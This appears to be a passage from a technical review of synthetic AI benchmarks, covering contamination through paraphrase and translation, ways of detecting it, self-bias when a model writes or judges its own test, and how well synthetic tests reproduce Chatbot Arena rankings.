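Their training experiment is more worrying for anyone who plans to replace old items with new ones. They rewrote half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, and trained Olmo 3 on the rewritten versions. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by just as much on the half it had never seen. Its accuracy did not rise on a related detective test, but it was close to guessing on that test.

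With fewer duplicates in the training data, at a level Spiesberger and colleagues consider realistic, three models were still 10 to 11 points more accurate on unseen items than after clean training. That level seems high. Each item had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, but 125 items were duplicated at once, so 5% of the data resembled MuSR, and the models went through the data up to ten times.

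Pombal and colleagues' generation code is public, and generating an English item costs about a cent. For $1,000, a developer could produce 100,000 English practice items with the same generator and meta prompt. A model trained on them might do better on the next edition of the test without having seen any of its items.

### Contamination across languages

Translating test questions doesn't remove the advantage a model gets from training on them. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B's MMLU score rose from 45.3% to 74.3% after training on a Chinese translation of the test. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (Yao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven languages by training LLaMA3-8B on translations of MMLU's test questions and testing it on the English originals. The model's score rose from 63.8% to 80.6% after training on the Spanish version, but only to 65.3%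 after training on the German one. Training on the English questions raised it to 98.0%.

They also tested whether the models could reproduce the English answer options word for word. The original model scored 10.0%, the English-trained model 73.3% and the Spanish-trained model 2.4%. By this measure, the model trained on the test in Spanish appeared less contaminated than the original model, which hadn't been trained on the test.

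*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) reports similar results with Arabic. Four small models improved on English MMLU after training on Arabic translations, with Mistral-7B rising from 57.7% to 69.0%. A contamination detector based on word probabilities did no better than chance. The Arabic questions were added to the normal training data, so some of the gain may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions.

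All three experiments trained on translations and tested in English. A developer of a Portuguese or Swahili test has the opposite worry, that the target model learned the item in English. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe this path as poorly characterised. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) provides some evidence from translation tests. It finds that Bloomz, which was trained on the FLORES-200 sentences, benefits from that training even on language pairs it did not train on. Once Bloomz has memorised a sentence in the target language, even a rather different input can make it reproduce that sentence.

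### A search that needs a translation first

Suppose the target model's training data contains this question:

> A train leaves Porto at 14:05 and reaches Lisbon at 17:15. How long does the journey take?

The railway company's generator then writes a Portuguese item:

> Um comboio parte do Porto às 14h05 e chega a Lisboa às 17h15. Quanto tempo demora a viagem?

An overlap search looks for sequences of words that appear in both texts. These two share only "a" and "Porto", never two words in a row, so the search finds nothing. The company then translates its item back into English:

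> A train leaves Porto at 14:05 and arrives in Lisbon at 17:15. How long does the journey take?

Now nine consecutive words match, from "Lisbon" to "take". A search for eight-word sequences flags the item, but the 13-word rule that OpenAI used for GPT-3 would still miss it. Both would miss it if the training question described a train from Madrid to Seville at different times.

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) translated a training corpus into 36 languages. It searched the English documents for benchmark text before translating them, because a search of the translations would miss it.

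Overlap searches sometimes work across languages without this step. The report on *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, describes finding hundreds of translated benchmark problems by matching sequences of eight tokens. One match paired an English training example with an Urdu test item. The shared sequences were probably numbers, formulas or names, so this method is more likely to help with mathematics than with questions about festivals.

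### Searching for text and images

Overlap searches take little compute, but they miss most rewordings even within one language. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the published filters of several AI companies on the semantic duplicates they had confirmed. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search that also matches similar words, and lists 36 benchmark items that only this search flagged.

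Embedding search goes further by comparing meanings, but it produces false positives. Spiesberger and colleagues found that only 60% to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed MuSR scores, so a developer who deleted every item with a close neighbour would lose many good ones. The usual remedy, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to have a strong model read the closest matches and decide which are duplicates. Yang and colleagues also point out that only multilingual embedding models can match a translation, so for a low-resource language it's safer to translate the item into English first.

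A developer can check pictures by comparing fingerprints. A program shrinks each image to a coarse pattern of light and dark and stores it as a short code. Resized or recompressed copies keep nearly the same code, so this check would catch a picture taken from TextVQA. It can miss a heavily cropped copy, and a second photograph of the same departure board gets a different code. A match also doesn't show whether the question was in the model's training data.

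A prompt's text can also leak without its picture. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these text-only leaks, which can happen before a model has trained on any images, from leaks of the picture and its question together. Fingerprinting cannot detect text-only leaks.

All these searches require the training data, which only the developer has for most leading models. Outsiders can search known benchmarks and public datasets, but beyond that they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour.

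### Changing the item and watching the score

One such sign is that a model gets the original right but fails a changed version that is no harder. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) change the picture so that a different option becomes correct, for example by replacing a speed-limit sign that reads 35 with one that reads 45.

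They deliberately contaminated two open models to test this. The clean Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62.0% on the original MMStar items and 78.2% on the edited versions, which were evidently easier. After three rounds of training on the test items, it scored 99.0% on the originals and 56.0% on the edited versions. Removing the image was a less dependable test of contamination. Without images, one contaminated LLaVA model scored 8.7%, lower than the clean model's 19.4%.

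The gap is convincing, but an accidental leak would probably produce a smaller one than three rounds of training. The method also discards most of the test. Only about a third of MMStar's items remained, because the image editor often failed to produce a picture that matched the new answer. A developer of a new test could avoid the editing by photographing two versions of each scene and publishing only one.

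Abbas and colleagues suggest treating it as a sign of contamination when a model gives the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. They compare the rate of agreement with the 6.25% expected from random guessing. That baseline is far too low for a good model, because a model that is right 90% of the time in each language must give the same answer in all three at least 70% of the time, whether or not it has seen the test.

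### What PaCoST found on MMBench-Live

PaCoST, a method from Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, tests whether a model is more confident about the original wording of a question than about a paraphrase. The model answers both versions, and each time a follow-up question asks whether its answer is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is its confidence, $c_i$ for original question $i$ and $c'_i$ for the paraphrase. With $\bar d$ as the average of the differences $d_i=c_i-c'_i$ over $n$ items, and $s_d$ as their standard deviation, the test statistic is

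$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the average is significantly above zero, PaCoST classifies the benchmark as contaminated. In the original validation, it correctly separated questions that two models had trained on from questions they hadn't.

Liu and colleagues applied it to MMBench and MMBench-Live, their version with new questions and recent web images. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The effect size here is the average gap divided by its standard deviation.

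| Test | Average confidence gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.0118 | 0.097 |
| MMBench-Live | 0.0060 | 0.059 |
| Three sets with edited images | 0.038 to 0.042 | 0.19 to 0.22 |

The confidence gap on MMBench-Live is about half the gap on MMBench. The difference between the two gaps is about 2.5 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it amounts to about half a percentage point of confidence. Both gaps are highly significant ($p = 9.5\times10^{-11}$ for MMBench and $2.9\times10^{-6}$ for MMBench-Live), so by PaCoST's rule MMBench-Live is contaminated too.

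The contamination verdict is almost certainly wrong, at least for the exact questions, because Qwen2.5-VL came out in early 2025, before the models that wrote them, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A likelier explanation is that the paraphrases were slightly clumsier than the originals, which would lower the model's confidence without any memorisation. If so, about half of MMBench's gap may have the same cause.

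The larger gaps on the sets with edited images add to the doubt. Adding an object to a picture can't make a model remember the question's wording better, so the measure must also be responding to something else. Liu and colleagues count these gaps in favour of live updating, but they also call PaCoST a proxy that mainly detects memorised text and can't identify leaked images. The dates of the questions and pictures are better evidence that MMBench-Live was new to this model.

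### Private, sealed and regenerated tests

Keeping the items private prevents contamination after release, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Outsiders discovered the wrong answers in MGSM and the garbled Icelandic in ARC because they could read the items. The loss is worst for languages that nobody on the developer's team speaks. Secrecy also doesn't stop a company from testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a finding that companies tried up to 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing one.

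Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam instead. Companies submit their final models before anyone outside a small committee sees the tasks, and the organisers run every model under the same conditions. Beforehand, the organisers publish a hash of the encrypted test, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. Afterwards they release everything, so outsiders can check the answers. Each exam works only once, but this drawback matters less when a generator can write the next one with little effort.

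Recent images also stop being new over time, since they are new only to models that finished training before the images appeared. MMBench-Live searches Google by upload date, so it can also collect an old photograph that someone has uploaded again.

Regeneration also makes scores harder to compare over time. Across six models, the rank correlation between MMBench and MMBench-Live was 0.83 for overall scores but only 0.43 for scores on individual tasks. If a model gets 80% on one edition and 76% on the next, the new edition may be harder, or the model may have seen the old one. Cruz and Aji cite GSM1k, a new set that imitates GSM8K. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on GSM1k, which is evidence of contamination only if its problems are no harder than GSM8K's.

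A developer can separate the two explanations by running several older models on both editions, preferably models that finished training before the first edition existed. If they all lose about four points, the new edition is harder. If their scores hold steady and a newer model's score drops, the newer model was probably trained on the old items or similar ones.

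## Bias toward the model that wrote the test

Suppose the railway company has GPT-5.5 write its test, then runs GPT-5.5 and four rival models on it, and GPT-5.5 scores highest. It may be the best travel assistant, but it may also have written the kinds of questions it handles well, or reference answers that repeat its own mistakes. This unfair advantage is called self-bias, and it can arise even on completely new items.

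### Two ways to measure self-bias

*Silencer* compares a model's results on its own test with its results on a human-written one. Because the two tests may differ in difficulty, the method first divides the model's score $s$ by $\bar s$, the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

$$B=\frac{s_{\text{own}}}{\bar s_{\text{own}}}-\frac{s_{\text{human}}}{\bar s_{\text{human}}}$$

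Suppose a model scores 80% on the test it wrote, where the reference models average 64%, and 60% on the human-written test, where they average 50%. Its score is 1.25 times the reference average on its own test and 1.20 times on the human-written one, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.05. Most of the 20-point gap between its scores comes from the human-written test being harder for all the models.

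Xu and colleagues don't use a human test. They take the average rank that a model receives on its own test and subtract the average rank it receives on its peers' tests:

$$b_i=\theta_{i,i}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_{i,j}$$

Here $\theta_{i,j}$ is the rank of model $i$ on model $j$'s test, and $n$ is the number of models. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative result means the model's own test favours it. If its average rank is 1.2 on its own test and 1.5 on its peers' tests, the result is −0.3.

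The two measures have opposite signs and different units, so their values can't be compared. They also fail in different ways. The *Silencer* measure depends on the models not having trained on the human test. If the model in the example had trained on it and scored 70%, its ratio would be 1.40 and its measured self-bias would be −0.15. If the reference models had trained on it instead and averaged 55%, the model's 60% would give a ratio of 1.09 and a measured self-bias of 0.16.

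Some of the seven generators in the *Silencer* study may well have been trained on the human tests. ConStat, a contamination detector, flagged two generators on the mathematics test and four on the language test. The evidence is partly circular, though, because ConStat predicts a model's score on the human test from its scores on synthetic tests and treats any excess as contamination. The two models flagged in mathematics, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, are reasoning models, and they might do relatively better on human-written problems even without having been trained on them.

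The measure that Xu and colleagues use works in languages with no human test, but it depends on the peer models being fair. Suppose three models are equally good. Model A rates all three the same, while B and C each put themselves first and the other two tied for second. If ties share the better rank, as they evidently do in the study, A ranks itself 1 and gets a 2 from both peers, for a result of −1. B ranks itself 1 and gets a 1 from A and a 2 from C, for a result of −0.5. A therefore looks the most biased, although it is the only fair model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative self-preference and not distance from the truth.

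### Shared wrong answers

In *Silencer*, seven models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote multiple-choice tests with BenchMaker. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these biases correspond to about six percentage points in mathematics and three and a half in language understanding.

Three further experiments tested possible causes of the bias. In the first, each generator reworded human questions and kept the human answers, to isolate style. In the second, another model reworded and answered the generator's questions, to isolate the choice of questions. In the third, each generator answered human questions and its answers were used as the reference, to isolate wrong reference answers.

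| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Sum of the three | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The paper attributes 67% of self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong reference answers. These percentages are shares of the sum of three effects. That sum is larger than the self-bias it is supposed to explain, so the effects must overlap or the measurements must be noisy. The percentages are therefore rough, but wrong reference answers are clearly the main source of self-bias.

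The figure for the choice of questions is the least certain. Having people reword and answer so many questions was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did both instead. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as GPT-4o, which comes from the same company, GPT-4o gets credit for them. The figure for wrong reference answers doesn't have this problem, because it comes from human questions with human answers.

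A short proof in the paper explains why a model tends to do well against its own reference answers. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. If the model also wrote the reference answer, the two match with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. If model $j$ wrote it, they match with probability $\sum_y p_i(y)\,p_j(y)$. Averaged over all $T$ models, answering one's own items gives an advantage of

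$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_y\bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2,$$

which is never negative. Whether the answers are correct doesn't enter into it.

The proof covers only the average, so a single model can score lower on its own test than on another model's. Suppose model A answers "$36" in 60% of its attempts and "$33" in the rest, while model B always answers "$36". B matches its own reference answer every time and A's 60% of the time. A matches B's reference answer 60% of the time but its own only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$).

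### Pooling several generators

*Silencer* is also the name of a remedy that uses several generators. They pool their attribute lists and reword one another's questions. Each generator then reads all the generators' answers to its items, with their reasoning, and reconsiders its reference answers. Finally, a program mixes items from all the generators into one test. These are the results in mathematics:

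| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With the changes to individual items | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| With an equal mix of generators as well | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| With a weighted mix instead | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Mixing the generators' items accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in self-bias, and much of that is dilution. In an equal mix from five generators, only a fifth of the items are a model's own, so a self-bias of 0.100 shrinks to about 0.020 if the other items are neutral. Equal mixes had a self-bias of 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Generators still have some advantage over models that wrote no items, which matters if only some of the target models are generators.

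The program starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the mixed test. It then weights each generator's items based on how well results on them correlate with the mixed results, and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. With three generators, this lowers self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030, so a developer with three can skip it. The method also gives more weight to items whose results agree with the majority, so if most of the generators share a weakness, an unusual but better set of items gets less weight.

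Across three subjects and two generation methods, the full procedure raised the average correlation with human tests from 0.655 to 0.833. Part of this gain comes directly from reducing self-bias, because the models that wrote the tests were among those compared. The procedure uses about 30% more tokens. Reconsidering the reference answers raised the share that o3-mini judged correct from 87.7% to 89.2%, so more than a tenth were probably still wrong.

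### When the generator also scores the answers

Open-ended items need a judge, which can add a bias of its own. Xu and colleagues studied this with translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per translation direction, using the meta prompt of Pombal and colleagues. All three then translated every text, and the model that had written it scored the translations from 1 to 6. These are the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish:

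| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model ranks first on the test it wrote, so a developer choosing a translation system would get a different winner from each test. Claude ranks last on the tests written by the other two models. In Kurdish, though, Gemini showed no self-bias (0.005).

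The team isolated the effect of writing the test by replacing the three judges with MetricX-QE, a separate translation scorer. They then isolated the effect of judging by having each model score translations of human-written sentences from FLORES-200.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
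| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Claude's results fit that conclusion, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when they only judged than when they both wrote and judged. The human sentences differ from the generated texts, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, judging alone produced more bias than writing alone for all three models, so a developer who can change only one role should change the judge.

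It isn't clear why writing the texts gives an advantage. A generator that must also supply a translation may avoid texts it can't translate. When Gemini wrote Bemba texts along with reference translations, the MetricX-QE score of its translations improved from 8.49 to 2.73, where lower is better. But leaving out the reference translations didn't remove self-bias, which in Bemba fell slightly for Gemini and grew for the other two models.

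The team also suggests that models are better at handling their own broken texts. In one Aymara text, Gemini repeated a single word more than fifty times, then translated the whole string as "various other activities". The study's percentages imply that Gemini repaired 12 of its 89 broken texts in translation, GPT-4.1 repaired eight and Claude five. Those differences are too small to explain much across 400 texts.

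### Varied texts and strong languages

Since each model's texts resemble one another, Xu and colleagues tested whether choosing more varied ones would help. They compared the 50 most similar, a random 50 and the 50 most varied from each model's 200 Bemba texts and 200 Aymara texts.

| Role and texts used | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only, most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
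| Writes only, random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writes only, most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Writes and judges, most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Writes and judges, random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Writes and judges, most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

In the study's figures, the variety of the texts affects writing bias most for Claude. From the most similar to the most varied texts, Claude's result changes by 0.250, GPT-4.1's by 0.101 and Gemini's by 0.070. This contradicts the study's description of the effect as strongest for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and more modest for Claude.

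The random texts are the fairer baseline because a developer would otherwise use an unfiltered set. Compared with them, the filter reduces writing bias somewhat for all three models. When the generator also judges, the filter reduces bias for Gemini but makes almost no difference for the other two, because varied texts don't correct the judge's own bias.

Xu and colleagues also argue that self-bias nearly disappears in languages that models write well. For translation from English into Bemba or Aymara, it never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Their results on chat prompts are less consistent:

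| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

The argument holds for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself about as much in English as in Bemba. A developer therefore can't assume that an English test is free of self-bias.

Easy items can also hide the effect. In translation from Chinese to English, all three models averaged at least 5.998 out of 6 on Gemini's test, which left almost no room for favouritism. Even so, each model gave its own translations the highest average. The bias might reappear with harder texts in the same languages.

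### Judges and their own answers

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better or because it is too weak to detect its own errors, so the preference isn't necessarily bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for the quality of the judge, and most of the apparent self-preference goes away. For Llama 3.3 70B judging mathematics answers, the measured rate falls from 29.4% to 4.4%. More remains for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose rate falls from 46.6% to 18.9%.

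Comparing a model judge's scores with those of human graders is a more direct check. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) contains 236 questions about literary and linguistic analysis. Human graders gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, the order reversed, and it gave Gemini 52.9% and itself 56.0%. It scored every model lower than the humans did, but the gap was only about four points for itself, compared with 11.5 for Gemini and between 9.5 and 11 for Claude Fable 5, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek R1. The humans and the judge graded answers from separate runs, which could explain part of the difference.

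A complete reference answer seems to leave less room for favouritism. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each mark the same puzzle answers. Each target model's scores differed by at most 1.6 points between judges, and no judge favoured its own family. With an earlier, fragmentary set of reference answers, Opus 4.8 had given Claude models 1.4 points more than the other two judges did. A judge with no reference answer, as in the prompt used by Pombal and colleagues, has even more room for favouritism.

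Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to prevent bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behave like them. Models can also share a preference for model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. It found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. A shared preference for model-written text would distort a comparison between models and people, but not necessarily one between two models.

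### Results with newer models

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent replication. It tests models as judges. Each item has two conversations, one with a deliberate flaw, and the model must choose the better conversation and identify the flawed turn and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the main set and came second of 21 models. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set from the same kinds of source documents, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The new set had only 107 usable items, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but both models' ranks moved in the direction expected if models do better on tests they wrote.

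Other studies find little self-bias on average. Zheng and colleagues, whose tests include Chinese and image-based items, call the advantage for models from the same family as the test's writer modest overall. *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on cases it had written and 36–37% on cases written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3.

In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, models scored on average only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family, but this average hides large effects in both directions. GLM-5.1 did 25.5 points better on its family's tasks and GPT-5.4 mini did 28.2 points better, while MiniMax M3 did 19 points worse. Without its own family's tasks, GLM-5.1's score drops from 50.3% to 46.4%, level with the model in third place.

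Some of these gaps may come from differences in difficulty. In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had eight models write multiple-choice questions about indirect and playful Chinese comments, and people confirmed the answers. GPT-5.5 got 97.3% of its own questions right but only 63.0% of the other models' questions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 89.8% and 59.7%. Claude's gap is mostly because its questions were easy, since the other seven models averaged 87.3% on them. On GPT-5.5's questions, the other seven averaged 78.4%, which is 18.9 points below GPT-5.5's own score, so difficulty doesn't fully explain its gap.

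People had confirmed the answers, so shared mistakes probably didn't cause that lead. GPT-5.5 may instead recognise how it tends to phrase a correct option. The effect isn't universal, since only three of the eight models came first on their own questions, and Kimi K2.6 came last on the questions it wrote, with 31.8%. Four of the other models scored exactly 88.65% on GPT-5.5's questions, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

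Hong and colleagues deal with self-bias by leaving a model's own questions out of its score, but each model is then scored on a slightly different set of questions. Claude's easy questions count toward GPT-5.5's score but not its own, which puts GPT-5.5 ahead by 63.0% to 59.7%. On the questions that neither model wrote, Claude leads by about 60% to 57%. Two models should therefore be compared only on questions that neither wrote.

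That rule is awkward to apply when many models write items. *MathDuels* (2026), in which models write mathematics problems for one another, instead uses a Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates each solver's ability and each problem's difficulty together. Solvers therefore gain little from easy problems. About 39% of the valid problems were so easy that every model other than the author solved them.

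Letting software supply the answers removes shared mistakes. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) had three models propose questions about whether a software version meets a stated requirement. They discarded the models' answers and kept an item only if two independent programs agreed on the answer. None of the six models tested did significantly better on items from its own family, though with 60 such items per family the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14 points worse on its own family's items. The other five models all did slightly better on theirs, as would happen if Gemini's items were the hardest.

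### When one generator is enough

A developer can use a single generator if it isn't one of the models being compared. When Tang and colleagues changed the generator, the 19 models that had written neither set of prompts stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The choice of generator mainly affected that generator's own rank.

The approach also works when the quality gaps are large. Xu and colleagues had their three generators rank three weaker open models in Bemba, and all three put Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3-32B third. They report that GPT-4.1 was biased toward Qwen3-32B, but in their results it gave that model an average rank of 2.56, worse than the 2.34 and 2.29 from the other two generators.

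Evaluating models related to the generator requires the same care as evaluating the generator itself. A smaller model from the same family, or one trained on the generator's output, may share the generator's mistakes even though it didn't write any of the test.

The railway company wants to include GPT-5.5 in its comparison, so it could generate the test items with a model it doesn't plan to deploy. GPT-5.5 could still write the fare questions, as long as the reference answers come from the price list. Replies to complaints have no such list, so GPT-5.5 should not write those items or judge the replies.

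## Whether synthetic benchmarks rank models correctly

The railway company will use its test to choose a travel assistant, so the test has to rank the models correctly. Checking individual items can't show whether it does, because sound and varied items may still measure something passengers don't care about. The usual method is to run the test on models that already have a trusted ranking and compare the two rankings. For general capability, the trusted ranking usually comes from Chatbot Arena users' votes.

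### Pairwise accuracy on four models

Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that a benchmark puts in the same order as the trusted ranking. For example, among four of the vision-language models that Pombal and colleagues tested, Chatbot Arena ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, followed by GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL-72B. The synthetic test ranked Qwen2-VL-72B first and kept the other three in the same order.

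Four models make six pairs. The rankings agree on the three pairs without Qwen2-VL and disagree on the three with it, so pairwise accuracy is 3/6, or 0.5. A random order would also get 0.5 on average, although only one model is out of place here. One misplaced model lowers pairwise accuracy less in a longer list. $n$ models make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the full set of 12 makes 66. The rankings disagree on ten of these, so pairwise accuracy is 56/66, or 0.8485.

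Many papers report Kendall's tau instead, which is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total. It contains the same information, since

$$\tau = 2 \times \text{pairwise accuracy} - 1.$$

Neither measure accounts for the size of the gaps between models. Swapping two models that are nearly tied on Chatbot Arena counts against a benchmark as much as ranking the worst model above the best.

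### Zero-shot Benchmarking against Chatbot Arena

Pombal and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 items for each test and judge the answers. They compared the resulting model rankings with those from standard benchmarks, mostly closed tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They combined the standard benchmarks either by averaging each model's scores or by averaging its ranks (the Borda count). If model A beats model B by ten points on one benchmark and loses by one point on each of four others, A has the higher average score but B has the better average rank.

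They also ran the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, translated into the other languages with Google Translate, and judged the responses the same way. They treat the result as an upper limit for synthetic items because the prompts came from Chatbot Arena itself. The table shows how many model pairs each method ordered the same way as Chatbot Arena.

| Test | All pairs | Synthetic items | Standard, averaged | Standard, Borda | Arena-Hard prompts |
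|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 231 | 198 (0.8571) | 191 | 205 | 209 |
| Chinese | 231 | 193 (0.8355) | 191 | 197 | 208 |
| French | 66 | 56 (0.8485) | 50 | 48 | 55 |
| Korean | 78 | 66 (0.8462) | 62 | 64 | 72 |
| Vision-language, English | 66 | 56 (0.8485) | 54 | 54 | – |

The synthetic items beat averaged benchmarks everywhere, but in English and Chinese they lose to the Borda count. A developer who already has English benchmark scores could therefore get a better ranking by averaging ranks instead of writing new items. Synthetic items look more useful in French and Korean, partly because the existing benchmarks are poor. The four French benchmarks have pairwise accuracies between 0.59 and 0.76, and the Korean benchmark KMMLU has an accuracy of 0.55, barely better than chance.

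The vision-language lead is only two pairs, and it would have disappeared if Qwen2-VL had come first on the synthetic test instead of third. Pombal and colleagues reported 0.8485, or 56 pairs, in the first version of their paper. The conference version raises this to 0.8636, or 57 pairs, but the model ranks it lists still give 56. MMMU alone does at least as well, with 57. Self-bias had no obvious effect here, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth on its own test and third on Chatbot Arena.

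The English results have a similar discrepancy. For the same set-up, the figure is 0.8571 (198 pairs) in the main results and 0.8528 (197 pairs) in the follow-up experiments. One pair hardly matters, but some of the paper's comparisons depend on differences not much larger.

Arena-Hard's lead in English plausibly comes from its coding prompts, as Pombal and colleagues suggest. When Llama 3.3 classified the prompts by type of request, it labelled 253 of the 500 Arena-Hard prompts as coding, but none of the synthetic ones in any of the four languages. In English, 84% of the synthetic items are requests for advice, ideas or creative writing. A model that is popular on Chatbot Arena because it programs well therefore can't earn a higher score on the synthetic sets for that skill. A developer could test this explanation by adding coding to the attribute lists.

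For translation, the trusted ranking was a different one, from the WMT24 competition, in which professional translators assess the systems. The synthetic test ordered 113 of 143 pairs of systems correctly across 11 language directions. Specialised translation metrics ordered between 116 and 119 correctly, but they had the advantage of scoring the same professionally written texts that the trusted ranking was based on.

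### Test size, attributes and judges

Pairwise accuracy in English rose steeply over the first 100 items, but by only 2.5 points, or about six pairs, between 100 and 500. More items reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a systematic fault such as a lack of coding items, which leaves programming skill untested whether the benchmark has 100 items or 500.

Specifying all the attributes in the meta prompt, rather than only a topic, added over six points, or about 14 pairs, while requesting a reference answer added very little. Rewording the meta prompt wouldn't explain a gain that large, since the standard deviation across three wordings was 0.9 points in English and at most 1.75 points in any language. In French, though, the average over the three wordings was 0.828, slightly below the 0.833 for translated Arena-Hard prompts, so the one-pair lead in the table isn't reliable.

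Pombal and colleagues also tried seven models as generator and judge in every combination. These are some of the English results:

| Generator | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge: Llama 3.3 70B | Judge: Qwen2.5 7B | Judge: Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.818 | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.662 | 0.766 |
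| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.818 |

Replacing Claude as judge with the 7B Qwen model loses 35 pairs on Claude's items, compared with 23 for the worst change of generator when Claude is the judge. The choice of judge also matters for human-written prompts. Li and colleagues scored the same Arena-Hard prompts with four judges, and a measure of agreement that allows for statistical uncertainty ranged from 65.6% with Llama 3 70B to 90.9% with GPT-4-Turbo.

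Qwen judges often did better with Qwen's items than with Claude's. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges follow the required output format more reliably on items written by models from their own family. But at most 1.34% of judgments were unreadable in any combination, so format can explain only a little of the difference.

A good result in one language may not carry over to another. When Llama 3.3 both wrote the items and judged the answers, pairwise accuracy was 0.779 in English and 0.827 in Chinese, but 0.551 in Korean. With the 3B Qwen model as judge, accuracy in Korean fell to 0.308, so reversing the ranking would have made it more accurate.

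In Chinese, prompts written by the 3B Qwen model reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.844 with Claude as judge, slightly higher than Claude's own prompts. Such a small model is unlikely to write Chinese prompts as well as Claude does. A strong judge can probably separate strong models from weak ones even with mediocre prompts, so high pairwise accuracy is poor evidence that the prompts are good.

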